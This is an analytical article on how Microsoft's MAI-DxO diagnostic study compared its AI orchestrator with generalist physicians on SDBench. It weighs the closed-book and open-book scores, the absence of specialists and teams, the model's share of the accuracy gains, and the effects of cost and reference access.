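# The physician comparison in Microsoft's MAI-DxO diagnosis study

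## What Microsoft tested and what the doctors scored

MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator) is an experimental system that makes a language model work through a medical case as if it were a panel of doctors. Microsoft's AI division first described it in June 2025. A fuller study appeared in the journal *Science* on October 22, 2026, in which the system correctly diagnosed about 83% of 304 difficult hospital cases. Microsoft also gave the test to generalist physicians, such as primary care physicians, who do not specialize in one organ or disease. Working alone, they got about 22% right without reference material and about 36% with it.

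Those two percentages are the study's human baseline, the human test scores against which an AI system's score is compared. A baseline can be low because people are bad at the task, or because the test took away help they normally have or gave them work they would normally pass to someone else. The percentages alone don't show which of these reasons apply, so the value of the comparison depends heavily on how Microsoft set it up.

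### Sequential diagnosis and SDBench

Sequential diagnosis means reaching a diagnosis by choosing each question or test based on earlier answers. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), Microsoft's blog post of June 30, 2025, gives the example of a patient with a cough and a fever, whose doctor orders blood tests and a chest X-ray and looks at the results before diagnosing pneumonia. If the X-ray is clear, the doctor has to reconsider and perhaps order another test.

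Most earlier tests of medical AI put the symptoms, examination findings and laboratory results into one tidy paragraph and offered a choice of answers. Language models now get near-perfect scores on questions of that kind from the US medical licensing exam, so the exam is a poor way to tell good systems from very good ones. Dominic King, who runs the health unit at Microsoft AI, also objected to the format, telling Reuters that "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," as reported in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

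*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) restores the missing steps with the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, or SDBench, a simulated test that both doctors and AI systems can take. It uses 304 NEJM conference cases, published consecutively between 2017 and 2025. These are difficult hospital cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published for teaching, each with a known final diagnosis.

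The test-taker sees only two or three sentences at the start. One case opens with a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around the tonsils, which antimicrobial drugs have not helped. The test-taker can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the case file and responds to the questions and test orders. A second model, the Judge, scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. SDBench also adds up what the work-up would have cost, at $300 per visit plus a US price for each test, which penalizes test-takers who order everything.

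### How MAI-DxO works

MAI-DxO consists of prompts and control code that make one language model play five roles in turn, without additional medical training. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diseases and revises their probabilities after each finding. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best tell those diseases apart, while Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. Dr. Stewardship pushes for cheaper tests when they would work as well, and Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent. The system then asks a question, orders tests or gives its diagnosis. It can run on different models. Nori and colleagues developed it mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and then ran it on models from several companies, including Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok, DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama. Some 2026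 coverage, such as *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, shortens the system's name to DxO.

### From the preprint to the *Science* article

Microsoft has published the study twice, first as a preprint (a paper released before outside experts have reviewed it) and then as an article in *Science*. Discussions often cite figures from both versions together. The preprint came out with King and Nori's blog post in June 2025. A later copy of the preprint is dated September 1, 2025, and its headline figures match those in the post. The *Science* article has the same title and the same fifteen authors as the preprint, according to the citation on the benchmark's public page (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, *SDBench*). Microsoft announced the article the day it was published, in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026).

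The preprint had a single physician comparison, a closed-book arm. Microsoft recruited 21 doctors and told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. The *Science* version also reports a closed-book score, but adds an open-book arm. The Korean reporter 박 (2026) writes in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that doctors in this arm could use textbooks and search the internet.

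It also adds 325 cases of patients who came in through emergency departments, according to Antipov (2026) in *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab. The cases come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of US emergency visits.

The preprint's best results came from using OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model, while the main tests in the *Science* version used GPT-5. Microsoft again tried models from several companies. 凤凰网 names GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 as the strongest but gives no separate score for GPT-5.5.

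Antipov reports that all fifteen authors work at Microsoft and own shares in it, and nobody outside the company had repeated the results when the article came out. SDBench was an internal research tool in June 2025, but its code is now public, which makes part of the study easier to repeat. An outside group could rerun the AI side fairly cheaply once it had a license from the journal for the NEJM cases, and credentials and a data agreement for the hospital records. Repeating the physician side would be harder, because it means finding new doctors and having each of them work through dozens of cases.

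### The scores

The preprint figures below come from Nori and colleagues and the *Science* figures from Antipov. 박 gives the same *Science* figures in rounded form.

| Version | Cases | Who took the test | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, June 2025 | NEJM conference cases (56) | Physicians, closed-book | 19.9% |
| Preprint, June 2025 | NEJM conference cases (304) | MAI-DxO with o3 | 79.9% to 85.5%, depending on settings |
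| *Science*, October 2026 | NEJM conference cases | Physicians, closed-book | 22.3% |
| *Science*, October 2026 | NEJM conference cases | Physicians, open-book | 36.1% |
| *Science*, October 2026 | NEJM conference cases (304) | MAI-DxO with GPT-5 | 83.2% |
| *Science*, October 2026 | Emergency admissions (325) | Physicians | 46.8% |
| *Science*, October 2026 | Emergency admissions (325) | MAI-DxO | 80.3% |

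In the preprint, the doctors worked only on the 56 most recent cases, which Microsoft had held out from its own developers, while the AI systems did all 304. This difference does not favor the AI, because the systems tended to do slightly better on the 56 than on the full set. For the *Science* version, Antipov reports the doctors' 36.1% alongside the system's score on 304 cases but does not specify how many of those cases the doctors attempted.

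Doctors scored 22.3% on average without references and 36.1% with them. Yesil (2026), in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, writes that practicing generalists scored between 22% and 36%, which a reader would naturally mistake for the range of individual scores or the uncertainty around a single average. Individual scores varied more widely than that. In the preprint, the best of the 21 doctors reached 41% without references, which is higher than the open-book average a year later. The 36% figure is the right one for doctors who could look things up. The system is a little over twice as accurate as the doctors if the comparison uses 36%, and nearly four times as accurate if it uses 22%.

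The closed-book score also rose between versions, from 19.9% to 22.3%. The press reports that give the new figure don't explain the change, and neither does the benchmark's public page. Microsoft may have tested different doctors. Antipov lists emergency physicians among the participants, and the preprint had none, although those physicians may have worked only on the emergency cases. A change to the Gatekeeper or the Judge could also have raised the score.

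The rise could also be due to chance. The preprint's average comes from 764 diagnoses. If the later average comes from a new set of about the same size (an assumption), a difference of 2.4 points or more would occur by chance about one time in four. The true figure is probably higher, because the same doctors and cases recur many times within each set. The rise is therefore no reason to think that the second group of doctors was better than the first.

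### How much of the score comes from the underlying model

Most of MAI-DxO's lead over the open-book doctors comes from GPT-5 alone. In the *Science* version, Antipov reports, GPT-5 solved 78.9% of the NEJM cases without the virtual panel, and MAI-DxO solved 83.2%. GPT-5 therefore accounts for 42.8 of the 47.1 percentage points in the system's lead, or about nine tenths, and the panel of five roles adds the other 4.3. Even without the panel, GPT-5 was more than twice as accurate as the doctors, who could use textbooks and the internet.

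The preprint shows much the same thing. There o3 alone scored 78.6%, with a short prompt that did little more than explain how to ask questions, order tests and submit a diagnosis. What MAI-DxO added depended on the setting:

- With a spending limit it scored 79.9%, a gain of 1.3 points.
- With no limit it scored 81.9%, a gain of 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant.
- As an ensemble, where several panels work on the same case independently and a further panel picks the final answer, it scored 85.5%. That is a gain of 6.9 points, and Nori and colleagues did find this one significant.

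Other published figures for the gain from orchestration are larger. In an interview about the preprint, CMSWire's *Inside Microsoft's AI That Diagnoses Better Than Doctors*, Microsoft AI's chief executive Mustafa Suleyman put the improvement at about 10%. The preprint similarly reports an average gain of 11 percentage points, but that covers all the models Microsoft tried, and the weaker ones gained the most. A weak model benefits more from a routine that makes it keep a list of candidate diseases and look for contrary evidence. GPT-4o, for example, scored only 49.3% by itself. Neither figure describes the gain for o3 or GPT-5, the models used in the comparisons with doctors. Suleyman also predicted that, as models become commodities, the value would lie in orchestration and product integration. That may prove right commercially, but in this study the underlying models contributed more to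 the accuracy than the orchestration did.

The orchestration has a large effect on cost. In the preprint, o3 alone averaged $7,850 in tests and visits per case, while MAI-DxO with a spending limit scored slightly higher for about $2,400. Nori and colleagues describe a patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, who had swallowed hand sanitizer. With the simple prompt, o3 pursued antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain MRI and an EEG, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. Under MAI-DxO, the same model raised the possibility of a toxic exposure inside the hospital in the first round and asked about hand sanitizer before ordering anything. The patient admitted to drinking it, a toxic alcohol panel supported this, and the total cost was $795. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, but the averages also show lower costs with MAI-DxO.

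The system's cost savings and its top accuracy come from different settings, but reports of the *Science* article tend to combine them. 凤凰网 relays Microsoft's statement that the system costs a half or even a third of what doctors cost, shortly after giving its accuracy as 83%. According to Antipov, MAI-DxO without a spending limit ordered about $5,431 of tests per case, while the doctors ordered about $4,725, so the system cost more than the doctors at its highest accuracy. It became cheaper only when the developers added a budget constraint, at $2,241 per case with 80.9% accuracy, or $1,303 with 79.6%. Those scores are still far above any physician average in either version of the study, but they are within about two points of GPT-5 alone, so the orchestration accounts for very little of the accuracy in the cheaper settings.

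## Which doctors took part, and which did not

The doctors in Microsoft's comparison were mostly generalists, and each worked alone. In a hospital, cases this difficult usually go to specialists, and several doctors work on them together. This difference may partly explain the doctors' low scores.

### The 21 doctors in the preprint

For the preprint, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians who practiced in the US or the UK. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, who look after inpatients with many kinds of illness. Their median experience was 12 years, with an interquartile range of 6 to 24 years, so inexperience is unlikely to explain their low average score.

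Experience may also matter less than expected once a doctor has qualified. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues analyzed how about 2,000 doctors and medical students answered online teaching cases (*Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, 2019). Attending physicians, who have finished their training, got 63.9% right. Residents and fellows, who are still training, got 65.5%, and the difference may be due to chance. Medical students did clearly worse, at 55.8%.

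The preprint has no breakdown by country and no separate score for the four hospital doctors. A separate score would have been useful, because diagnosing inpatients with unexplained illnesses is closer to a hospital generalist's daily work than to a family doctor's. But with only four doctors, it would have depended heavily on each one's skill.

The doctors' average score was 19.9%, and the best doctor scored 41%. Some of that spread is luck, since the doctors completed only 36 cases each on average. If all 21 had been equally good and had each done 36 cases, about two thirds of them would have scored within seven points of the average, and the highest score would probably have been about 33%. A score of 41% therefore suggests real skill, unless that doctor did far fewer cases than the others. On 10 or 15 cases, a score of 40% could easily be luck. The preprint doesn't give that doctor's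 number of cases, and its chart of individual results includes anyone who did at least 10.

The claim that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as doctors is based on this group's average accuracy. The same version of the system (79.9%) was about twice as accurate as the best of the 21 doctors. Even GPT-4o, a much weaker model than o3, did better than the best doctor.

In *AI vs doctors*, a commentary on the preprint, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy object that 21 generalists are too few to support broad conclusions about how well humans diagnose. This objection is weak as a point about sample size, because the gap between MAI-DxO and the doctors was about 60 percentage points, and another 21 generalists might have averaged only a few points more or less.

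The objection is stronger when it is about which doctors were missing, because testing even a thousand generalists working alone would not show what a cardiologist or a hospital department can do.

### The doctors in the 2026 version

Less is public about the doctors behind the *Science* figures. According to DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese column, they came mainly from general practice and general internal medicine and worked independently. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, similarly describes primary care doctors and general physicians who worked individually with reference material. Neither report gives the number of doctors behind the 36%, their experience or their countries, or states whether any of the original 21 came back.

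It is also unclear whether the same doctors took part in both the closed-book and open-book arms. If Microsoft used two different groups, some of the 14-point difference between the arms could come from differences between the doctors rather than from access to reference material.

The press reports don't specify which doctors did which cases. If the emergency physicians Antipov mentions did the 325 emergency cases, the doctors' 46.8% score on those cases comes partly from people working in their own field, which would make the comparison fairer there than on the NEJM cases.

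Several news reports mentioned who was absent. Сизов notes that specialists or teams usually handle such cases and that neither took part. 박 credits the same point to the technology site TechCrunch. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) also warns that the doctors were not specialists working together.

### How a difficult case moves through a hospital

Nori and colleagues illustrate the usual route with a patient who has an undiagnosed cancer. The primary care physician forms the first hypotheses and refers the patient to an oncologist, who oversees the advanced tests and reaches the diagnosis. A generalist would not normally manage those later steps.

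Barnett and colleagues cite research in which the final diagnosis differed from the referring doctor's in 21% of ordinary referrals to subspecialists. In most of the others, the specialist kept the diagnosis or made it more precise. The journal, however, picks its conference cases because they are difficult and instructive.

In one such case, much of the work would come after a referral. The preprint includes a transcript of MAI-DxO working on the case of a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling, whose scans showed thickened tissue around her heart and blood vessels. After three rounds of questions and one of blood tests, the system raised Erdheim-Chester disease as a possible diagnosis. In this rare disorder, certain white blood cells build up in tissues around the body. The system ordered a needle biopsy of tissue beside the kidney, specified which stains the laboratory should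 use, and added leg X-rays and a test for a particular gene mutation. The Gatekeeper described the cells and listed the stains they had taken up, but did not name a disease.

In a hospital, a radiologist would probably take that sample, and a pathologist would examine it and usually give an opinion on what the cells meant. A hematologist or rheumatologist might have been the first to suspect the disease. In SDBench, the test-taker has to do all of this thinking. The Gatekeeper's rules forbid it to interpret results, so a family doctor who ordered the right biopsy would still have to recognize a pattern that most family doctors never see.

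Doctors in SDBench also cannot refer a patient. In practice, a generalist who quickly realizes that a patient needs a hematologist has done a large part of the job, but gets no credit for it here. A diagnosis with the right general category of disease but the wrong cause gets 3 out of 5 from the Judge, which counts as incorrect, even though the right category may be enough for a good referral.

Microsoft measured whether one generalist could complete the entire work-up, including the part that generalists normally hand over to specialists. It did not measure how good the doctors' first hypotheses were, whether they would have referred the patient to the right person, or what the hospital would eventually have concluded. The AI faced the same rules, so the two scores are comparable on this task. The doctors' score is harder to use as a measure of how often patients like these get a correct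 diagnosis.

### Why Microsoft chose generalists

Nori and colleagues say they recruited only generalists because the cases span too many diseases for any single specialty to cover.

DoNews describes an example from the *Science* version in which a patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 by itself pursued nerve disorders and missed the diagnosis. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with earlier gastric bypass surgery and a diet with little fruit, and a vitamin C test confirmed scurvy. A neurologist might have seen this patient for the falls, a hematologist for the bruising and a dentist for the gums, so it isn't obvious which of them Microsoft should have recruited.

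The cases span many specialties, which is a good reason not to give all 56 to a group of cardiologists. It is a weaker reason to leave specialists out altogether, because Microsoft could have matched each case to a suitable one. Telling a doctor that a case belongs to rheumatology gives away part of the answer, but the test could have avoided this by letting generalists choose which specialist to refer each case to. Microsoft could also have let several doctors with different specialties discuss each case, which is closer to what a hospital does.

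Nori and colleagues concede that their physician results are a first-order approximation and that generalists might refer the harder cases. They consider it unrealistic to expect one doctor to master the full range of cases. They ask whether AI systems should be compared with individual physicians or with hospital-like teams of generalists and specialists, but leave the question open.

Microsoft's stated goal is medical superintelligence. According to Сизов, the company defines this as the ability to outperform the strongest human-led health systems in medical reasoning and coordination. A comparison with lone generalists can't show whether MAI-DxO is near that goal, because a health system's strength lies largely in passing patients to people who know more about their problem.

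A generalist working alone is a better comparison for places where no specialist is available, and the preprint mentions remote and under-resourced settings as ones where the system could help. The comparison is still imperfect there, because SDBench lets the test-taker order a scan-guided biopsy or a genetic test at will, and a clinic without specialists will often lack those too.

### Would specialists or teams do much better?

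Neither version of the study tested this, but two older studies are relevant. One used the same series of published cases and included expert diagnosticians. The other measured how much combining several doctors' answers improves accuracy.

#### Experts on conference cases from 1969

*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) tested an early diagnostic program on NEJM conference cases. It compared the program with the clinicians at Massachusetts General Hospital, where the cases came from, and with the discussants, experts who reason through a case at the conference before the pathologist reveals the answer. The journal had published both groups' opinions.

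The 19 cases contained 43 major diagnoses. The researchers gave credit for a diagnosis if someone stated it firmly or listed it first among the remaining possibilities.

| Result | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, stated firmly | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, first on a list of possibilities | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Incorrect diagnoses given | 11 | 13 | 13 |

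The discussants found 81% of the diagnoses, the hospital's clinicians 65% and the program 58%. The discussants' figure is close to MAI-DxO's 83%, but this may not mean that MAI-DxO has only matched a good expert.

The two percentages measure different things, though. The discussants had all the findings that the journal published ahead of the pathology results, so other people had already chosen the questions and tests. Microsoft's doctors started with two or three sentences about each case and had to find the rest themselves. Miller and colleagues also counted diagnoses rather than cases, so someone who found two of a patient's three diseases got credit for two, whereas the Judge in SDBench gives one mark for the whole answer.

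The researchers reviewed 42 cases and kept the 19 in which the program's knowledge base covered every major diagnosis. They judged the excluded diagnoses to be no rarer or more complex than the included ones, but 19 cases is a small sample, and both the diseases and the available tests have changed since 1969.

The study still gives some support to the objection, because experts did very well on cases from this series, and better than the clinicians at a leading hospital. It does not support the stronger idea that experts would solve almost every case. Even with the findings laid out for them, the discussants missed 8 of the 43 diagnoses and gave 13 wrong ones. Because no generalists working alone took the test under the same conditions, there is no way to tell how much of the discussants' advantage over Microsoft's doctors comes from expertise and how much from being given the findings.

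#### Pooling several doctors' answers

Barnett and colleagues used 1,572 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and students write teaching cases and solve each other's. Each person worked alone and submitted a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The researchers merged the lists by computer, giving a diagnosis one point for each first place, half a point for each second and a third of a point for each third. An individual or group was counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top three on their list.

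Individuals were right 62.5% of the time. Pairs did 12.5 percentage points better, groups of five did 17.8 points better, and groups of nine were right 85.6% of the time. When the researchers accepted only the group's first choice, groups of nine were right 70.3% of the time. Merging answers works because people who know the answer tend to agree, while those who don't tend to make different mistakes.

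In this study, 54 specialists scored 66.3% on 166 cases in their own fields. Individuals from other fields scored 63.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pairs of non-specialists scored 77.7% on such cases, and groups of nine scored 85.5%. Adding a second opinion therefore helped much more than finding the right specialist. If the same held for NEJM cases, replacing Microsoft's generalists with individual specialists would have changed the result less than critics expect, and letting the generalists pool their answers would have changed it more.

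There are good reasons to doubt that it would hold. The platform's cases came with the key findings already written out, and participants found them much easier than Microsoft's doctors found theirs. Specialists may have only a small advantage on a typical teaching case but a large one on a disease that a generalist has never seen. Nearly 80% of the platform's participants were students or trainees. According to MDedge, Fihn suggests in an editorial that an individual score of 62.5% reflects either difficult cases or many inexperienced clinicians, who may benefit more from pooling.

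*Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) studied general practitioners, who are more like most of Microsoft's recruits. It also found that combining independent diagnoses improved accuracy. The groups in both this study and Barnett's were simulated, so nobody discussed a patient with a colleague. Doctors in real teams can share knowledge and catch each other's mistakes, but they can also defer to a confident senior doctor who is wrong. Barnett and colleagues note that there is little evidence on how much working in groups improves diagnosis.

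Barnett's study gives a rough idea of how much pooling might raise the open-book score of 36%. Going from one person to nine added 23 points in that study, and the same gain here would bring the score to about 59%. It also removed about 60% of the errors, and the same proportional reduction here would bring the score to about 75%. Both estimates are below MAI-DxO's 83%, the second by only about 8 points. I would not put much weight on either, since pooling can't help with a case that none of the doctors can solve, and a team of specialists would know things that nine generalists don't. The objection is probably right that a team would narrow the gap considerably, but the evidence doesn't establish that a team would close it.

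#### Is MAI-DxO itself a team?

GPT-5 did nearly as well without the virtual panel, so DoNews makes the contest sound more lopsided than it was when it describes an AI consultation team beating doctors who worked alone. The panel helped the newer GPT-5.5 more, raising its score from 72% to almost 87% according to Сизов, but even 72% is twice the doctors' open-book average.

The complaint applies better to the preprint's 85.5%, which comes from the ensemble setting, a form of pooling. The doctors' 19.9% involved no pooling. A fairer comparison for a lone doctor is a single panel with no spending limit, which scored 81.9%, although this narrows the gap by only 3.6 points.

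Microsoft could estimate the effect of pooling the doctors' answers without recruiting anyone new. The 21 doctors gave 764 diagnoses on 56 cases, nearly 14 separate answers per case. Counting how often the most common answer was correct would give a first estimate of how well a group of generalists could do, and counting how often at least one doctor was correct would show how much knowledge the group had between them.

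## What the doctors were allowed to look up

Microsoft's doctors worked without help from colleagues, and in the preprint they had no reference material either. The *Science* version added an open-book arm, where doctors could look things up and averaged 36.1%, compared with 22.3% in the closed-book arm. The difference seems to reflect access to textbooks and the internet, though other factors could have produced some of it.

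### The closed-book rule

Nori and colleagues barred the doctors from using search engines such as Google and Bing, language models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and any other online source of medical information. The preprint's list of banned sources does not include printed textbooks, but King and Nori wrote in their blog post that the doctors had no access to textbooks or colleagues.

The doctors took the test in a text-chat window. The preprint describes no software that blocked other websites or recorded what the doctors had open, so the rule against looking things up seems to have relied on their honesty. Their low scores suggest that they mostly followed it, since a doctor who found the published case would have had the answer.

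The study banned online searches partly for fear that doctors would find the published cases. The NEJM cases are online, and the text a doctor sees at the start could be used almost unchanged as a search query. One case from May 2025 opens with a 52-year-old man in a hospital in Argentina who has a fever, respiratory failure, cloudy patches on his lung scans and a hematocrit (the share of his blood made up of red cells) of 56.9%. Few other patients in the medical literature will match all of those details. The cases are behind a paywall, but a doctor with a subscription could probably have found the diagnosis within minutes.

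Nori and colleagues also wanted to measure what doctors can do alone. If the doctors had used ChatGPT, the study would partly have compared one AI system with another. Banning only chatbots would not have prevented this, because some search engines now show AI-written summaries that could contain hints. King and Nori described the aim as a fair comparison with "raw human performance."

Doctors could have found the published answers on the open internet, so it made sense to keep them off it. That risk doesn't justify taking away their textbooks, because a textbook doesn't contain the solution to a case that came out after it. Microsoft could have given the doctors an offline library of textbooks and guidelines, so that they could check, for example, which blood test confirms a rare disease.

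The only remaining reason for banning textbooks is an interest in doctors' unaided ability. This makes sense if the aim is to measure how much medicine doctors know from memory. It is a much weaker reason if the result is meant to show how well they diagnose patients, because doctors in a clinic can consult books.

The rule was fair in that it also applied to the AI. In the preprint, MAI-DxO couldn't search the web either. But the rule put the doctors at a greater disadvantage. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of medical text, possibly including some of these cases, so it has less need to look anything up. Doctors can't memorize thousands of rare diseases. They learn the common ones well and look up the others when a patient doesn't fit, which the rule prevented.

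### Criticism of the ban

The ban drew criticism after the preprint came out. In *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, the technology news site The Stack questioned whether Microsoft's claim was right, pointing out that the doctors could not use search engines or refer patients to specialists and worked without colleagues, textbooks or AI.

Nori and colleagues had already conceded most of this. They write that limiting search engines may not reflect how doctors practice. In their limitations section, they add that doctors can normally consult colleagues, textbooks and even language models, as well as electronic medical records, which often contain care guidelines.

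The dispute was more about where Microsoft disclosed the facts than about the facts themselves. The preprint's abstract describes MAI-DxO as four times as accurate as generalist physicians and doesn't mention that the physicians had no references. King and Nori open their post with a similar claim about "experienced physicians" and explain the restriction only near the end. Someone who read only the beginning of either document would have assumed the doctors worked as they usually do.

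### What the open-book arm allowed

Descriptions of the open-book arm are brief and mostly agree. Reuters reported that the doctors used "textbooks and the internet." International Business Times' *A New Microsoft AI Diagnosed 83% Of Complex Medical Cases* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) both mention textbooks and online references, and 박 mentions textbooks and internet searches. Сизов mentions only reference materials.

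The table compares this with the closed-book rule in the preprint. The reports describe the closed-book arm of the *Science* version only as doctors working without references, so its exact instructions may have differed from the preprint's.

| Aid | Closed-book arm, preprint | Open-book arm, *Science* version |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks | No | Yes |
| Search engines and medical websites | No | Yes |
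| Language models | No | Unclear |
| Colleagues and specialists | No | No, doctors worked individually |

The open-book arm therefore answers the part of the criticism that concerns books and websites. It doesn't answer the part about colleagues.

#### Could the doctors use language models?

None of the five reports states whether doctors in the open-book arm could use a chatbot. The phrase "textbooks and the internet" may or may not include chatbots, since ChatGPT is on the internet. Even if doctors could not use chatbots, an ordinary search could have brought up an AI-written summary, which was one reason Nori and colleagues gave for banning search engines in their study.

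The doctors' 36% score is some evidence against heavy chatbot use. GPT-5 alone solved 78.9% of the NEJM cases, so doctors who routinely gave their cases to a model of that quality and accepted its answers should have scored far higher. Occasional use is harder to rule out. If doctors got 22.3% right by themselves and 78.9% right when they relied on such a model, they would have reached 36.1% by relying on it in about a quarter of cases. This is only a rough guide, because doctors don't always accept a model's advice. But if they did use chatbots, the 36% doesn't measure how doctors perform with conventional references, and the comparison is partly between two ways of using AI.

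#### Could they find the published answers?

Microsoft's original objection to internet access still applied in the open-book arm, because the NEJM cases were online. The press reports don't explain how Microsoft dealt with this. It could have blocked the journal's website, told the doctors not to search for the case, or checked their search histories afterwards and discarded any case where a doctor had found the article. These methods would not have worked equally well, because an instruction depends on the doctors following it, and blocking one website leaves other pages about the same patient available.

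If the whole improvement came from doctors stumbling on the published diagnosis, they would have needed to find it in about 18% of the cases. Solving those cases, plus 22.3% of the remaining 82%, gives a score of about 36%. The true share was lower if books and websites also helped in legitimate ways, so 18% is an upper limit. This assumes that the two arms were otherwise alike and that looking things up did not lead doctors astray.

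A leak of up to 18% could account for the entire effect of references. It matters less for the comparison with MAI-DxO, because any answers that doctors found online raised their score, and the gap between them and the AI would have been wider without those answers. Strict safeguards could have lowered the doctors' score. If Microsoft blocked medical journals to hide the cases, for instance, doctors lost sources that they would use for a real patient, and 36% would be too low.

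The emergency cases avoid most of this problem because they come from hospital records, not published articles with a worked-out answer. Doctors got 46.8% of these cases right, but neither EconoTimes nor 박 mentions whether the doctors had references. Scoring doctors on the emergency cases both with and without references would be a cleaner test of what references add.

### Did references cause the improvement?

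The doctors' open-book score of 36.1% is 13.8 percentage points higher than their closed-book score of 22.3%, or about 1.6 times as high. Access to references reduces MAI-DxO's lead by a little less than a quarter, from 60.9 points to 47.1.

This assumes that the two arms differed only in the references. That assumption would be safer if both arms had the same cases and either the same doctors or doctors assigned at random. Microsoft may have done this, but the press coverage doesn't describe how it assigned doctors or cases.

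#### Different doctors

If the arms used different doctors, the open-book group may have been better. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large if the groups were reasonably big. The best doctor in the preprint scored 41%, about 21 points above the average, which would be typical if the 21 doctors' scores had a standard deviation of around 11 points. Fewer than one in 20 random pairs of 21-doctor groups from such a pool would differ by 7 points or more, and a difference of 14 points would be very rare. Even with only eight doctors in each group, a difference of 14 points would occur about one time in 80.

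A systematic difference between the groups is more worrying than a chance one. Microsoft may have recruited the open-book doctors later, through another channel, or with a larger share of hospital generalists. If hospital generalists are better at these cases, which seems plausible, a group with more of them would have scored higher even without a textbook.

Using the same doctors in both arms would remove this problem, but a doctor who had already worked through a case without references would remember it the second time and might have thought about it in between. Each doctor would therefore need different cases in the two arms.

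#### Different cases

The cases vary greatly in difficulty. Nori and colleagues note that the final diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to a newborn's low blood sugar caused by a biologically active tumor. An arm that happened to contain more familiar diseases would score higher for that reason alone.

The preprint's doctors all worked on the 56 held-out cases. Nori and colleagues randomized the order for each doctor so that the same cases didn't always come last, when the doctors might be tired. The preprint had only one arm, so this randomization doesn't help with the comparison between the two arms in the *Science* version. The reports don't specify which cases the doctors in each of those arms attempted.

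Microsoft could have dealt with both problems with a simple design, giving every doctor some cases with references and others without, chosen at random so that each case appeared in both arms. The study wouldn't have needed to be larger. If the preprint's 764 diagnoses had been split evenly between the two arms, a difference of 13.8 points would have been about four times its standard error, assuming the diagnoses were independent. That would be strong evidence that access to references made the difference.

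#### More time and more tests

Even random assignment would not show how the references helped. A doctor who stops to read about a disease may also think longer about the patient or order another test, and some of the improvement could come from that rather than from what the doctor read.

The spending figures may reflect this. Doctors in the preprint spent an average of $2,963 per case, while Antipov's figure for doctors in the *Science* version is about $4,725. If the later figure describes the open-book arm, those doctors spent about 60% more than the doctors in the preprint. Nori and colleagues found that doctors who spent more tended to be more accurate, although the pattern was loose. The higher figure could have other explanations, such as a change in the price list or different cases.

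It makes little difference to a patient whether a doctor gets the right answer from a textbook or from a test the textbook prompted, so the extra effort is part of the effect of having references. It would be a problem only if the doctors who could use references had been more motivated from the start, for example because Microsoft paid them more or gave them fewer cases.

### Why references helped only so much

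References can help a doctor in SDBench choose tests and interpret results. The Gatekeeper refuses vague requests, and it reveals a finding unique to one disease only if the doctor orders the exact test for it. A doctor who half remembers such a test can look up its name. In the Erdheim-Chester case, a family doctor could have searched for the pattern of stains in the biopsy report and might well have found the disease that way.

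Looking things up helps only when the doctor has something specific to search for. A search for fever and breathlessness returns hundreds of diseases, and a textbook chapter on the wrong organ can make a wrong idea more convincing. Doctors in the open-book arm still missed nearly two thirds of the cases. One likely reason is that they often never suspected the right group of diseases and so didn't know what to search for. Or they may have rarely used the references they had. Records of their searches would help to distinguish these explanations, but the press reports don't mention any.

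Even a large error in the estimate would leave the doctors well behind. If references helped twice as much as Microsoft's test found, raising accuracy by 27.6 points, doctors would get about 50% of the cases right, and MAI-DxO would still be 33 points ahead.

In a 2025 *Nature* article, McDuff and colleagues had clinicians work on NEJM conference cases unaided and with search, but the study's design was too different from SDBench's to settle how much references help there. The clinicians saw the full case before they answered, so other people had already chosen the questions and tests. Search could help them recognize a disease but not decide what to order next.

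They also gave a ranked list of possible diagnoses, while SDBench accepts only one final answer, which affects how much searching can help. Someone who finds an unfamiliar disease in a search can add it near the bottom of a list without dropping their favorite, and still get credit if the scoring counts the whole list. A doctor in SDBench has to be confident enough in the disease to choose it over every other diagnosis.

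## How a doctor worked through a case and how the answer was marked

The doctors worked through each case in a chat window. They typed questions and test orders to the Gatekeeper, then submitted a final diagnosis, which the Judge marked.

### One case from start to finish

The preprint includes MAI-DxO's complete exchange on the woman with Erdheim-Chester disease, but no record of a doctor's session. The doctors used an identical Gatekeeper, so the exchange shows the kind of replies they got.

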